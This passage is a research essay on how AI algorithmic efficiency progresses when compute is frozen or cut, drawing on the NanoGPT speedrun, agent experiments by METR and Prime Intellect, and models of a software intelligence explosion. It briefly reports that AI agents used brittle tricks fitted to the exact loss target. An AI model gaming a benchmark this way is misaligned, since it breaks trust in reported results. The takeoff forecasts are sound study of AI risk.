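Normalisation is the clearest case of an idea that could have come earlier. For each number inside a network, batch normalisation subtracts the average over a group of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015. They first demonstrated it on handwritten digits, with a network of about 100,000 parameters trained for 50,000 steps of 60 examples each. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and example, this training takes about 1.8 × 10¹² operations. A late-1990s computer running 100 million operations a second would have needed five hours. The digits had been available since 1998, and researchers already knew that normalising a network's inputs helped. Something other than compute therefore delayed the idea by at least 15 years.

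The position of normalisation in the Transformer took less time to correct, under two years. The original design normalised after each operation, and GPT-2 moved this step to before the operation in 2019. In the small model used by Gundlach and colleagues, normalising first cuts training compute by almost half. That model has 3.6 million parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. One of the graphics cards used for the 2012 image network could have done this in under 20 minutes at full speed, or a few hours in practice, so a lack of compute can't explain even this short delay.

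Residual connections are also useful in small networks. He and colleagues introduced them in late 2015, and their tests included networks with fewer than two million parameters, trained on tiny photographs. A 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one when neither had the connections, and better when both did. But these networks also used batch normalisation, which was only ten months old, so residual connections may have appeared soon after the last technique they needed. Growing compute may have helped indirectly, since few people had a reason to train 56-layer networks until computers made them practical.

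These cases suggest that a lack of compute delayed the benefits of some important ideas, while others came late because nobody had thought of them or tried the right combination. The cases can't show which kind of delay is more common, because all four ideas are famous successes. A fairer test would start with a full list of methods, such as the 36 innovations Barnett collected, and estimate for each one when its ingredients became available and the smallest run that would have shown its benefit.

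### An apparent limit and a real one

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how much a classical algorithm can be improved. The Fourier transform separates a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about *N*² operations for *N* samples, or a trillion for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N*, or some 20 million for the same million samples. Over the next 60 years, nobody improved on this by more than a constant factor.

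On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer operations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new number of operations as roughly *N* × (log *N*)^0.9999999999999. The same release included a similar improvement for multiplying whole numbers, where the old limit of *n* log *n* was "widely believed to be optimal" (Harvey, 2026, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*). The savings are far too small to matter in practice, but they showed that the supposed limits could be beaten.

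Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved how few operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform with linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, with any constants as weights. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that about *N* × √(log *N*) operations are enough and that no circuit can use fewer, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The pool of ideas for reducing the logarithm's exponent looked empty for six decades but wasn't. It is empty now, because the proof rules out any further reduction in these circuits.

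Matrix multiplication followed a similar course. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as a power of *n*, and between 1990 and 2024 researchers lowered the best known exponent only from about 2.376 to 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI reduced it to 2.25, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Someone who had fitted Jones's law to the human results would have concluded that further progress was nearly out of reach, but that estimate would have reflected the limits of the human researchers as well as the ideas left in the pool. In METR's test on NanoGPT, by contrast, AI agents stalled where humans could still find improvements.

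Some of these results built directly on earlier ones. Harvey notes that the new multiplication algorithm extends one that he and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021. The lower bound for the Fourier transform uses a theory from the work on matrix multiplication, and the paper credits constructions that others posted online that autumn. But according to Aaronson, the October algorithm for matrix multiplication took a completely different approach from its predecessors. OpenAI published its successes without a count of failed attempts, so the results don't show how often combining earlier ideas works.

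A proven lower bound applies only to the quantity that the proof measures. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that the Fourier transform needs about *N* log *N* operations if no constant in the circuit is larger than one. Allowing larger constants lowers the bound. The new bound also excludes the time a computer spends moving data, which accounts for most of the running time of Fourier transforms in practice. As Maier points out, even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four or five for a million samples, before constant factors. Engineers might gain more from better use of memory, which the theorem does not limit.

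Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a language model. It would be hard even to state one, because developers keep changing what they want a model to do, whereas the Fourier transform has a single correct output. Testing a new way to train language models also requires training runs, even if an AI system came up with the method. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof without training anything, so a system that gets better at searching for proofs can make progress without larger experiments.

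## How far algorithms improve when compute does not grow

Experiments on training methods can use small models, though, and the hardware can stay the same for years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, contributors use eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to train a language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contributors may change almost anything about the network and its training except the training text, and they must usually repeat their runs to show that the model reliably reaches the target.

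### From 45 minutes to seven seconds

The contest started from a replication of GPT-2 by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a time of 6.7 seconds. In between, progress was far from steady:

| Period | Training time, in seconds | New records | Average cut per record | Average cut per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
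| May 2024 to January 2025 | 2,700 to 176 | 20 | 13% | 29% |
| January to July 2025 | 181 to 172 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| July to October 2025 | 172 to 141 | 15 | 1.3% | 6% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 141 to 86 | 37 | 1.3% | about 10% |
| March to October 2026 | 86 to 40 | – | – | about 10% |
| 28 October 2026 | 40 to 6.7 | 1 | 83% | – |

(The second row starts at 181 because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software.)

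By July 2025, the NanoGPT speedrun record had hovered around three minutes for half a year. Each improvement saved about a second or two, and the pool of ideas looked nearly empty. The record then fell by almost a fifth in little more than three months, on the same chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes with rough estimates of their effects. By those estimates, ten changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

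From July 2025 to March 2026, the gain per record stayed close to 1.3%. Monthly progress sped up because records came more often, rising from fewer than one a month in early 2025 to about seven a month the following winter. The contest fixes the hardware but not the amount of research, and more effort probably explains part of this increase. A cut of 10% a month compounds to about 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the standard estimate for language models as a whole.

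Brunborg's record came from a method that gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. It made training six times as fast, a larger gain than all earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. No trend line fitted in September would have predicted it. The jump rules out a thin-tailed pool close to its limit, but it is consistent with both a fat-tailed fixed pool and a growing space.

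Hints of this kind may help a small model more than a large one, which can memorise common phrases without them. Jordan and colleagues concede that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at scale. But many carry over to somewhat larger models. In their tests, the January 2025 methods trained a 350-million-parameter model 12 times as fast as its baseline, compared with 15 times for the small model. Jordan and colleagues also used the October 2024 methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576.

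The contest also differs from a compute freeze at a frontier laboratory because its target is fixed, so every record reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. In an hour, eight chips can complete one run of the original 45-minute program or 90 runs of a 40-second one, ignoring startup time. Near-frontier experiments do not shrink in this way, so in this respect the speedrun probably overstates how well progress would continue under a freeze. But the ban on changing the text has the opposite effect, since Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better training recipes.

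### Borrowed and invented ideas

The speedrun's contributors could also draw on research done elsewhere, most of it without a fixed budget. In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to classify the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast.

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7-fold |
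| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Skip connections in a pattern from 2015 image processing | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, imports account for more than half of the total. Most came early, when contributors were catching up with published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

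Without the imports, the speedup would be 4.8-fold in 22 months, or about 2.4-fold a year. Inventions alone give only about 1.3-fold a year. Neither figure measures how fast an isolated community would have progressed, because contributors might have thought of some of the imported ideas themselves but could not have made many of the adaptations without the original work.

METR also graded how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, from adjusting a setting to adapting a technique with some expertise, contributed a factor of 21 to the 31-fold speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record cut training time by 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

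This way of counting gives deep ideas too little credit if later ones depend on them. Muon is a rule for adjusting a network's parameters that evens out each update so that no single direction dominates. It cut training time by 21%. By October 2025, at least six later records had come from improving Muon, making it run faster or replacing part of it, and METR's method counts each of them separately. We would expect this pattern from recombinant growth. Muon was also used outside the contest to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models.

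METR takes its figure of a 700-fold speedup since GPT-2 from an analysis by Parker Whitfill, and also cites Hans Gundlach's estimate that the cost of training has fallen about 75-fold. Whitfill and Gundlach agree more closely on the number of operations, which fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years this compounds to between 27- and 41-fold, so a large part of the 700-fold speedup came from performing operations faster, for example with less precise arithmetic. These gains end when the chips reach their maximum speed. The annual fall in operations is also well below the standard rate of threefold a year, as we would expect for a small model if the largest gains appear only in large runs.

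### The price of an improvement

Falling gains per record would be a sign of fishing out, and so would rising effort per record. In July 2026, METR used a language model to estimate the effort behind all the records from the code and discussions. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that improved training time by a total of 9.8%, and METR raised the model's estimates by 58% to match their recollections.

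Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before about the nineteenth record, it had cost about $200. Most of the early ideas came from research that others had already paid for, so this twelvefold increase doesn't necessarily mean that ideas were running out. METR estimates that inventing a new idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as adopting an existing one.

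After that, the cost stayed flat while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's law, a constant cost for each proportional gain means that *β* is about zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The range is also too narrow to rule out a higher *β*. A *β* of 0.5 would have raised the cost by only 41% while efficiency doubled, and estimates this rough could easily miss that. The contributors said that their tools and intuition improved while good ideas became scarcer, and that these effects roughly cancelled out.

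The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days of a Christmas break, and the one that worked, paired-head attention, cut training time by 3.1%. The same contributor spent about another 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. METR does not count these hours. Spread over 18 records, they would more than double the estimated cost of each.

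Computing power hardly limited which ideas these two people could test. Each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, mostly using a single chip, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Their experience may be a poor guide to laboratories whose informative experiments cost thousands or millions of dollars each.

### The apple-picking model

If ideas are the bottleneck, AI agents that produce ideas cheaply should speed up progress at constant compute. So far they have helped less than their early results on such problems would suggest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents pick faster, but they can reach only the lower branches:

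share of apples left = *h* × e^(−*r_H* *x* − *r_A* *y*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*r_H* *x*)

Here *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, *x* is spending on people, and *y* is spending on agents. *r_H* and *r_A* are how fast people and agents, respectively, find the remaining apples. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only people can pick.

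Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. With *r_H* at 0.1 and *r_A* at 1 for each $1,000, the shares left on the tree are:

| Spending | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 81% |
| $2,000 | 82% | 74% |
| $3,400 | 71% | 71% |
| $10,000 | 37% | 70% |

The agents are ahead of people until spending reaches about $3,400. After that, they have almost nothing left to pick, and running them again adds almost nothing. A laboratory should stop paying for them earlier, at about $1,350, when people would pick just as many apples for the next dollar. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before. Each generation of agents therefore produces a one-time jump, and only a generation with a longer reach produces another.

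Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that work on AI itself, so the apples they pick help build taller agents. This process sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. The tree never grows, so this is still a fixed-pool model, with two searchers of different ability. They note that in reality a human discovery can open up new ones for agents, but they leave this out for simplicity.

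Failed attempts are rarely counted, but they were when Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 of the changes helped, a success rate of 3%. The contributor who tried 30 ideas over Christmas had a similar success rate. The agent succeeded mostly by adjusting existing settings, whereas the contributor invented a new form of attention.

### Where agents stopped

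The crossing point in the apple-picking table corresponds to what METR calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents would achieve more than people with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. To measure this horizon, METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The budget covered the cost of running the models and their experiments.

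The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5% and 1%, as much as one or two typical human records. Newer models kept making gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, so each further gain cost more than the last.

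The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If people needed $1,000 for each 1% gain instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient setup would lower the cost but probably not raise the largest gain.

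The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer particularly liked a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 devised after studying how long each training step took. Other changes were brittle tricks fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28.

The agents stalled because of their own limits, not because there were no ideas left to find. The record later fell almost thirteenfold from the 85.56 seconds at which they started, and even an automated system made some of the early progress. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its system cut the record by 2.8% in June, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

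A related contest allows a more direct comparison of searchers. It counts training steps instead of time, and contributors may change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) ran 18 models on this problem without internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, and the record claimed by people was 2,600. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and that record. The weakest closed 7%. Some runs lasted much longer than others, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text produced.

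The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments and returned to ideas that had failed earlier. After Fable 5 could no longer improve single settings, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had helped it set its previous record, because a new form of normalisation had made them useless. A setting that Opus 5 had already tuned became worth changing again after other parts of the recipe changed. In these runs, an idea's value depended on what else was in the recipe, as recombinant models assume, so rejected ideas could become useful later.

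Yet none of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents completed about 10,000 runs and briefly beat the human record, with 2,930 steps against 2,990, largely by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When the instructions required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. The company is unsure whether this lack of novelty reflects the contest or a real limit of the models. Either way, agents at constant compute have so far relied on people for new ideas and have been much better at combining those ideas than at producing their own.

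### Innovations under a compute cap

About half of the 36 innovations that Barnett collected would have survived under either of two caps, one set at eight H100 chips, the speedrun's hardware, and the other at GPT-2's training compute. The table gives Barnett's figures for six of the innovations, and its last column converts the operations into time on eight H100s at full speed. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

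| Innovation | Operations | Hardware speed, in trillions of operations a second | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 19 minutes |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | 37 minutes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 22 hours |
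| ZeRO | negligible | 50,000 | – |

A community with only the speedrun's hardware could have run the experiments behind many of the ideas the speedrun imported, though it might have needed far longer to think of those ideas. The speedrun's original 45-minute run takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The experiments in the Transformer paper used only as much compute as five or six such runs, and those for FlashAttention used the equivalent of about 84.

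A cap on operations would rule out a large experiment unless researchers could spread it over several budget periods, whereas a cap on hardware would often just slow it down. An experiment that occupied 64 chips for a week could run on eight chips for about two months if the model fit in their memory. Barnett therefore thinks the count overstates the effect of caps. ZeRO is an exception, because it is useful only with many chips, and its inventors tested it on hardware about six times as fast as eight H100s.

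A fixed compute cap might exclude more ideas over time. Barnett found that the hardware speed used to develop new innovations has been rising about 2.1-fold a year, which would bring the median to roughly 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers use more compute when they have more, so we can't infer from the trend how much they needed. The speedrun suggests that some kinds of idea still take very little compute to develop. Muon came out of small experiments in 2024, when the typical innovation in Barnett's collection already used far more hardware than the earliest ones.

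Closed laboratories may depend on ideas that took much more compute to find. Barnett also left out reinforcement learning, which could have different requirements.

### Chinese laboratories

Barnett also concludes that US export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because these states already have enough hardware for such research. Chinese laboratories, which might seem to offer a natural experiment, have had less compute than their American competitors but have continued to produce strong models. In Prime Intellect's comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closed 46% of the gap to the human record when run with Moonshot's own software, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

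But these laboratories also draw on work done elsewhere. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even this share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Moonshot and Zhipu AI could read about Muon as soon as its inventors published it. According to US officials, Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American models. This can make a model more capable without any new training method, and it transfers some of the benefit of the compute that went into the original.

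Borrowing can make a laboratory look much more inventive than it is. If the speedrun is representative, a developer that can borrow ideas gets several times as much improvement from each hour of work as one that has to invent them. Chinese companies' compute has also been scarce but still growing, so their record doesn't show what happens when growth stops.

Ideas have also travelled in the other direction. One of the speedrun's late inventions, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, drew partly on DeepSeek's Engram method. So laboratories with less compute do contribute ideas that others find useful. A better test would be to count the methods that Chinese laboratories published first and American ones later adopted, and compare how much compute each side needed to find its own methods. Even that test would cover a period when some laboratories had plenty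 of chips, whereas if compute stopped growing everywhere, there would be no better-equipped laboratory to borrow from.

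## What each model predicts if compute is frozen

Suppose every computer now working on AI keeps running but nobody adds another. Laboratories can run as many experiments each year as before, and their largest training run stays the same size. Depending on the model, algorithmic progress then stops within four years, slows gradually, continues as before or accelerates without limit. The example with 20 components helps explain why the models disagree, because it lets us change one assumption at a time.

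### The 20-component example at constant compute

The researchers in that example start with 190 possible pairs and test 50 a year. On average, 2.5 of the 50 work and each multiplies efficiency by 1.2, so efficiency grows 1.58-fold a year.

If the pool is closed, the researchers run out of pairs after 190/50 = 3.8 years. By then they have found 9.5 working pairs on average, which multiply efficiency by 1.2^9.5 = 5.7. Progress then stops suddenly, but only because all pairs are equally promising. Researchers who could recognise the better pairs and test them first would progress faster early on and then slow down.

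If every working pair becomes a new component and the hit rate stays at 5%, the researchers never run out of pairs to test. Efficiency keeps growing 1.58-fold a year, and after ten years, with 25 successes, it has risen 95-fold.

This result depends on a constant hit rate. If the hit rate instead halves whenever the number of components doubles, it is 1/*n* with *n* components, and 50 tests a year bring 50/*n* successes. The number of components then rises from 20 to about 37 in ten years, and efficiency rises only 24-fold. By the end of that period, efficiency is growing 28% a year and that growth rate is still falling, even though 190 untested pairs always remain.

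Better algorithms might also make tests cheaper. If tests become cheaper in proportion to efficiency *A*, the same chips can run 50 × *A* tests a year. With a constant hit rate, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to efficiency itself:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = 0.456 × *A*, and therefore *A* = 1/(1 − 0.456*t*)

Here 0.456 is the natural logarithm of 1.58. The first doubling takes 1.1 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 1/0.456, or about 2.2 years, at which point the formula gives infinity.

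| Assumptions | Gain after 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed pool | 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Closed pool, cheaper tests | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Successes become components, falling hit rate | 2.3 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Successes become components, constant hit rate | 2.5 | 6.2 | 95 |
| Successes become components, constant hit rate, cheaper tests | 11 | infinite after 2.2 years | – |

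In a closed pool, reducing the compute each test needs only makes progress end sooner, after 1.8 years instead of 3.8. In the growing space, this reduction matters more than the hit rate. If tests need less compute and the hit rate also halves with every doubling of components, the explosion comes after 2.8 years instead of 2.2. By the time there are 40 components, the hit rate has halved, but efficiency has risen 38-fold, so the researchers can run 38 times as many tests. To prevent the explosion, the hit rate would have to fall about as fast as efficiency rises.

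As algorithms become more efficient, tests with a fixed target, such as those in the NanoGPT speedrun, need less compute, but near-frontier experiments do not. Most research probably lies in between. If the compute needed for a test fell only with the square root of efficiency, the explosion would take 4.4 years.

Researchers could not tell from the first four years which kind of space they were in. At that point the closed pool is still ahead of the growing space whose hit rate falls. Researchers in the closed pool would also get no warning, because growing compute had been adding about 56 pairs a year, slightly more than they could test, which left a backlog. A community able to test 200 pairs a year would have had no backlog. Its efficiency would have grown about 1.7-fold a year before the freeze and then stopped growing.

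### Jones's law with constant effort

In Jones's law, a freeze on compute and staff means that research effort stays constant. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at the rate *g*, the law gives

*A* = (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*)

Efficiency then rises as a power of time instead of exponentially. The growth rate halves after 1/(*βg*) years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. If efficiency initially triples each year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.1.

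| *β* | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until the growth rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 243 | 59,049 | never |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41 | 334 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 14 | 42 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 0.9 |

The estimate of *β* was about 0.2 for computer chips and about 0.5 for chess. Progress continues in all of these cases, but at a *β* of 1, ten years of research at constant effort achieve about as much as two and a quarter years did before. The formula applies both to a fixed pool and to a growing space in which the hit rate depends only on efficiency.

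### AI systems as the researchers

Effort need not stay constant if AI systems do the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. If effort rises in proportion to efficiency, Jones's law becomes

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *g* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if the return to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. At the values for chess, where *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes 6% longer, and the eleventh takes almost twice as long as the first. When *r* is below 1, AI researchers make the slowdown gentler but don't prevent it. The exploding version of the 20-component example is this equation with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.

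The return to research, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, *r* is 2, and efficiency that initially triples each year would become infinite after 1.8 years. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.3, *r* is also 2, but this would take 3 years.

These equations let any number of researchers work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips do not shorten that sequence. A million AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on useful effort, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the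 usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation brings faster exponential growth but no explosion.

If nobody can use more than 500 tests a year in the 20-component example, efficiency still reaches ten times its starting level after two years, then grows at a constant rate of 95-fold a year. Such a ceiling can therefore rule out infinite growth and still allow alarmingly fast growth. Nobody has measured how high the real ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

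### When algorithms need larger runs

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is frozen, capability stalls once *A* reaches *T*. This takes 2.1 years if *A* starts at a tenth of *T* and triples every year, and happens immediately if *A* has already reached *T*.

AI systems that do research would not prevent the stall. If they made research ten times as fast, capability would reach the same limit in 2.5 months instead of 2.1 years. The systems would then stop improving, which would end the feedback from capability to research. They could still discover new algorithms, but nobody could use those algorithms until compute grew.

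This limit depends on the assumption that every algorithm needs large runs. Cunningham and colleagues think researchers might be able to redirect their search towards methods for smaller runs. That would move the limit, but the formula doesn't account for it.

### Two forecasts from the same law

The published forecasts mostly use Jones's law, with an exponent that divides the credit between research labour *L* and experiment compute *E*:

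d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × (*L*^*α* × *E*^(1−*α*))^*λ*

Whitfill and colleagues set *α* at zero in their main model, so only experiment compute matters. As they say, this rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It also implies that AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

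They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those plans, AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

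A complete freeze is outside the range of that forecast. The proportional rule describes only the long run. Taken literally, it implies that the time horizon would stop growing at once, but the underlying law allows a gradual slowdown. With a *β* of 1, efficiency would still rise 6.5-fold in five years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45%, so the horizon would become 2.3 times as long. At its past pace of doubling every seven months, it would have grown about 380-fold over the same period.

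Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which labour contributes to efficiency growth. If *α* is 0.5, *r* is 1 and the number of researchers triples every year, efficiency keeps growing 1.7-fold a year at constant compute. If the researchers are AI systems whose number depends on efficiency, this version becomes the feedback model that the paper's main assumption excludes.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models that feedback from the point when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. They set *α* at 0.5, so labour speeds up progress with an exponent of *αλ* instead of *λ*. Progress therefore accelerates only if *αλ*/*β* exceeds 1, which is stricter than requiring *λ*/*β* to exceed 1.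 Their central values of 0.6 for *λ* and 0.25 for *β* give 1.2. If research didn't need experiments, the same values would give 2.4.

They drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

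In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software alone compressed more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it compressed more than ten. A year of progress means what better software and growing compute had recently achieved together in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements.

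Most of this comes from the initial speed-up. With all inputs at their medians, the equations give about 23 doublings of software efficiency in the first year, or slightly less than three years of overall progress, but the pace never exceeds its starting level by more than about 14%. The model steadily lowers the return to research as software approaches its limits. After seven doublings, the return has fallen below 1, and progress gradually slows. The median forecast therefore depends more on the assumed eightfold jump in speed than on feedback.

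Davidson and Houlden based the eightfold jump partly on surveys of a few AI researchers and partly on the same formula, which gives 15-fold. The jump depends on how well thought can replace experiments, and with the substitution parameter from manufacturing it could not reach sixfold. Their estimate of the distance to the limits of software is even more speculative, because they start from the efficiency of human learning and then guess at the gains from better data and better learning algorithms.

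### Adjusting the past for constant compute

Researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a compute freeze would end those gains. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce their estimate of the return to research. Efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's estimate but every 16 months by OpenAI's, which kept the target capability fixed. Davidson and Houlden multiply their estimate of 3 by 9/16 to get 1.7, then lower it to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time.

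The evidence from language models could justify a larger cut or none at all. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions of 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency about 20-fold in runs of 10¹⁶ operations and 3,360-fold in runs of 1.3 × 10²². On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 37% of the larger. Replacing 9/16 with 37% and keeping the other steps would give a return of about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

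But that comparison is right only if compute is frozen at a very small scale. If laboratories had been able to train with 1.3 × 10²² operations throughout those years, and had made the same inventions at the same times, they would have achieved the full 3,360-fold gain without any growth in compute. The Transformer would have contributed a factor of 352 as soon as it appeared. With no reduction for scale, the return would be about 2.1.

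The level at which compute stops growing may therefore matter as much as whether it stops. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms halve the estimated pace of past progress for runs of 10¹⁸ operations, but this is little evidence of the pace for much larger runs.

### Cutting compute tenfold

If compute is cut rather than frozen, a company still has the models it has already trained, so losing nine tenths of its chips does not reduce its capability tenfold. It can keep training those models, but more slowly, and each new algorithm improves only the training that comes after it.

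We can express this by treating training as a single continuous run. Let *Q* be the effective compute accumulated so far. Each year the run adds *A* × *T* to *Q*, where *T* is now the number of operations per year, so the growth rate of *Q* is *AT*/*Q*. A tenfold cut in *T* initially cuts this rate to a tenth. As algorithms improve, the rate recovers until *Q* and *A* grow at the same rate.

Suppose that the cut also reduces research effort, after the adjustment for duplicated work, by a factor *m*. Let *N* be the long-run slowdown, comparing the two companies when they reach the same capability. The company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to get there, by a factor of 10/*N*, and Jones's law makes further improvements harder for it by (10/*N*)^*β*. So

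*N* = *m* × (10/*N*)^*β*, and therefore *N* = *m*^(1/(1+*β*)) × 10^(*β*/(1+*β*))

The slowdown equals *m* when *β* is zero and approaches tenfold when *β* is very large, because algorithms can then make up for almost none of the lost chips. If research effort rises with compute to the power 0.45, *m* is 2.8 for a tenfold cut in compute. With a *β* of 1, takeoff would be 5.3 times slower.

In 2026 simulations with the AI Futures Model, a set of equations for forecasting takeoff, a company whose compute drops tenfold and then stays constant is slowed about sixfold (80% interval 3.5 to 8) relative to one whose compute stays constant without the drop. The slowdown would be larger relative to a company whose compute keeps growing. The simulations assume that the company never has to train a model from scratch. If a new design required that, having fewer chips would delay it more.

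### Whether the feedback is strong enough

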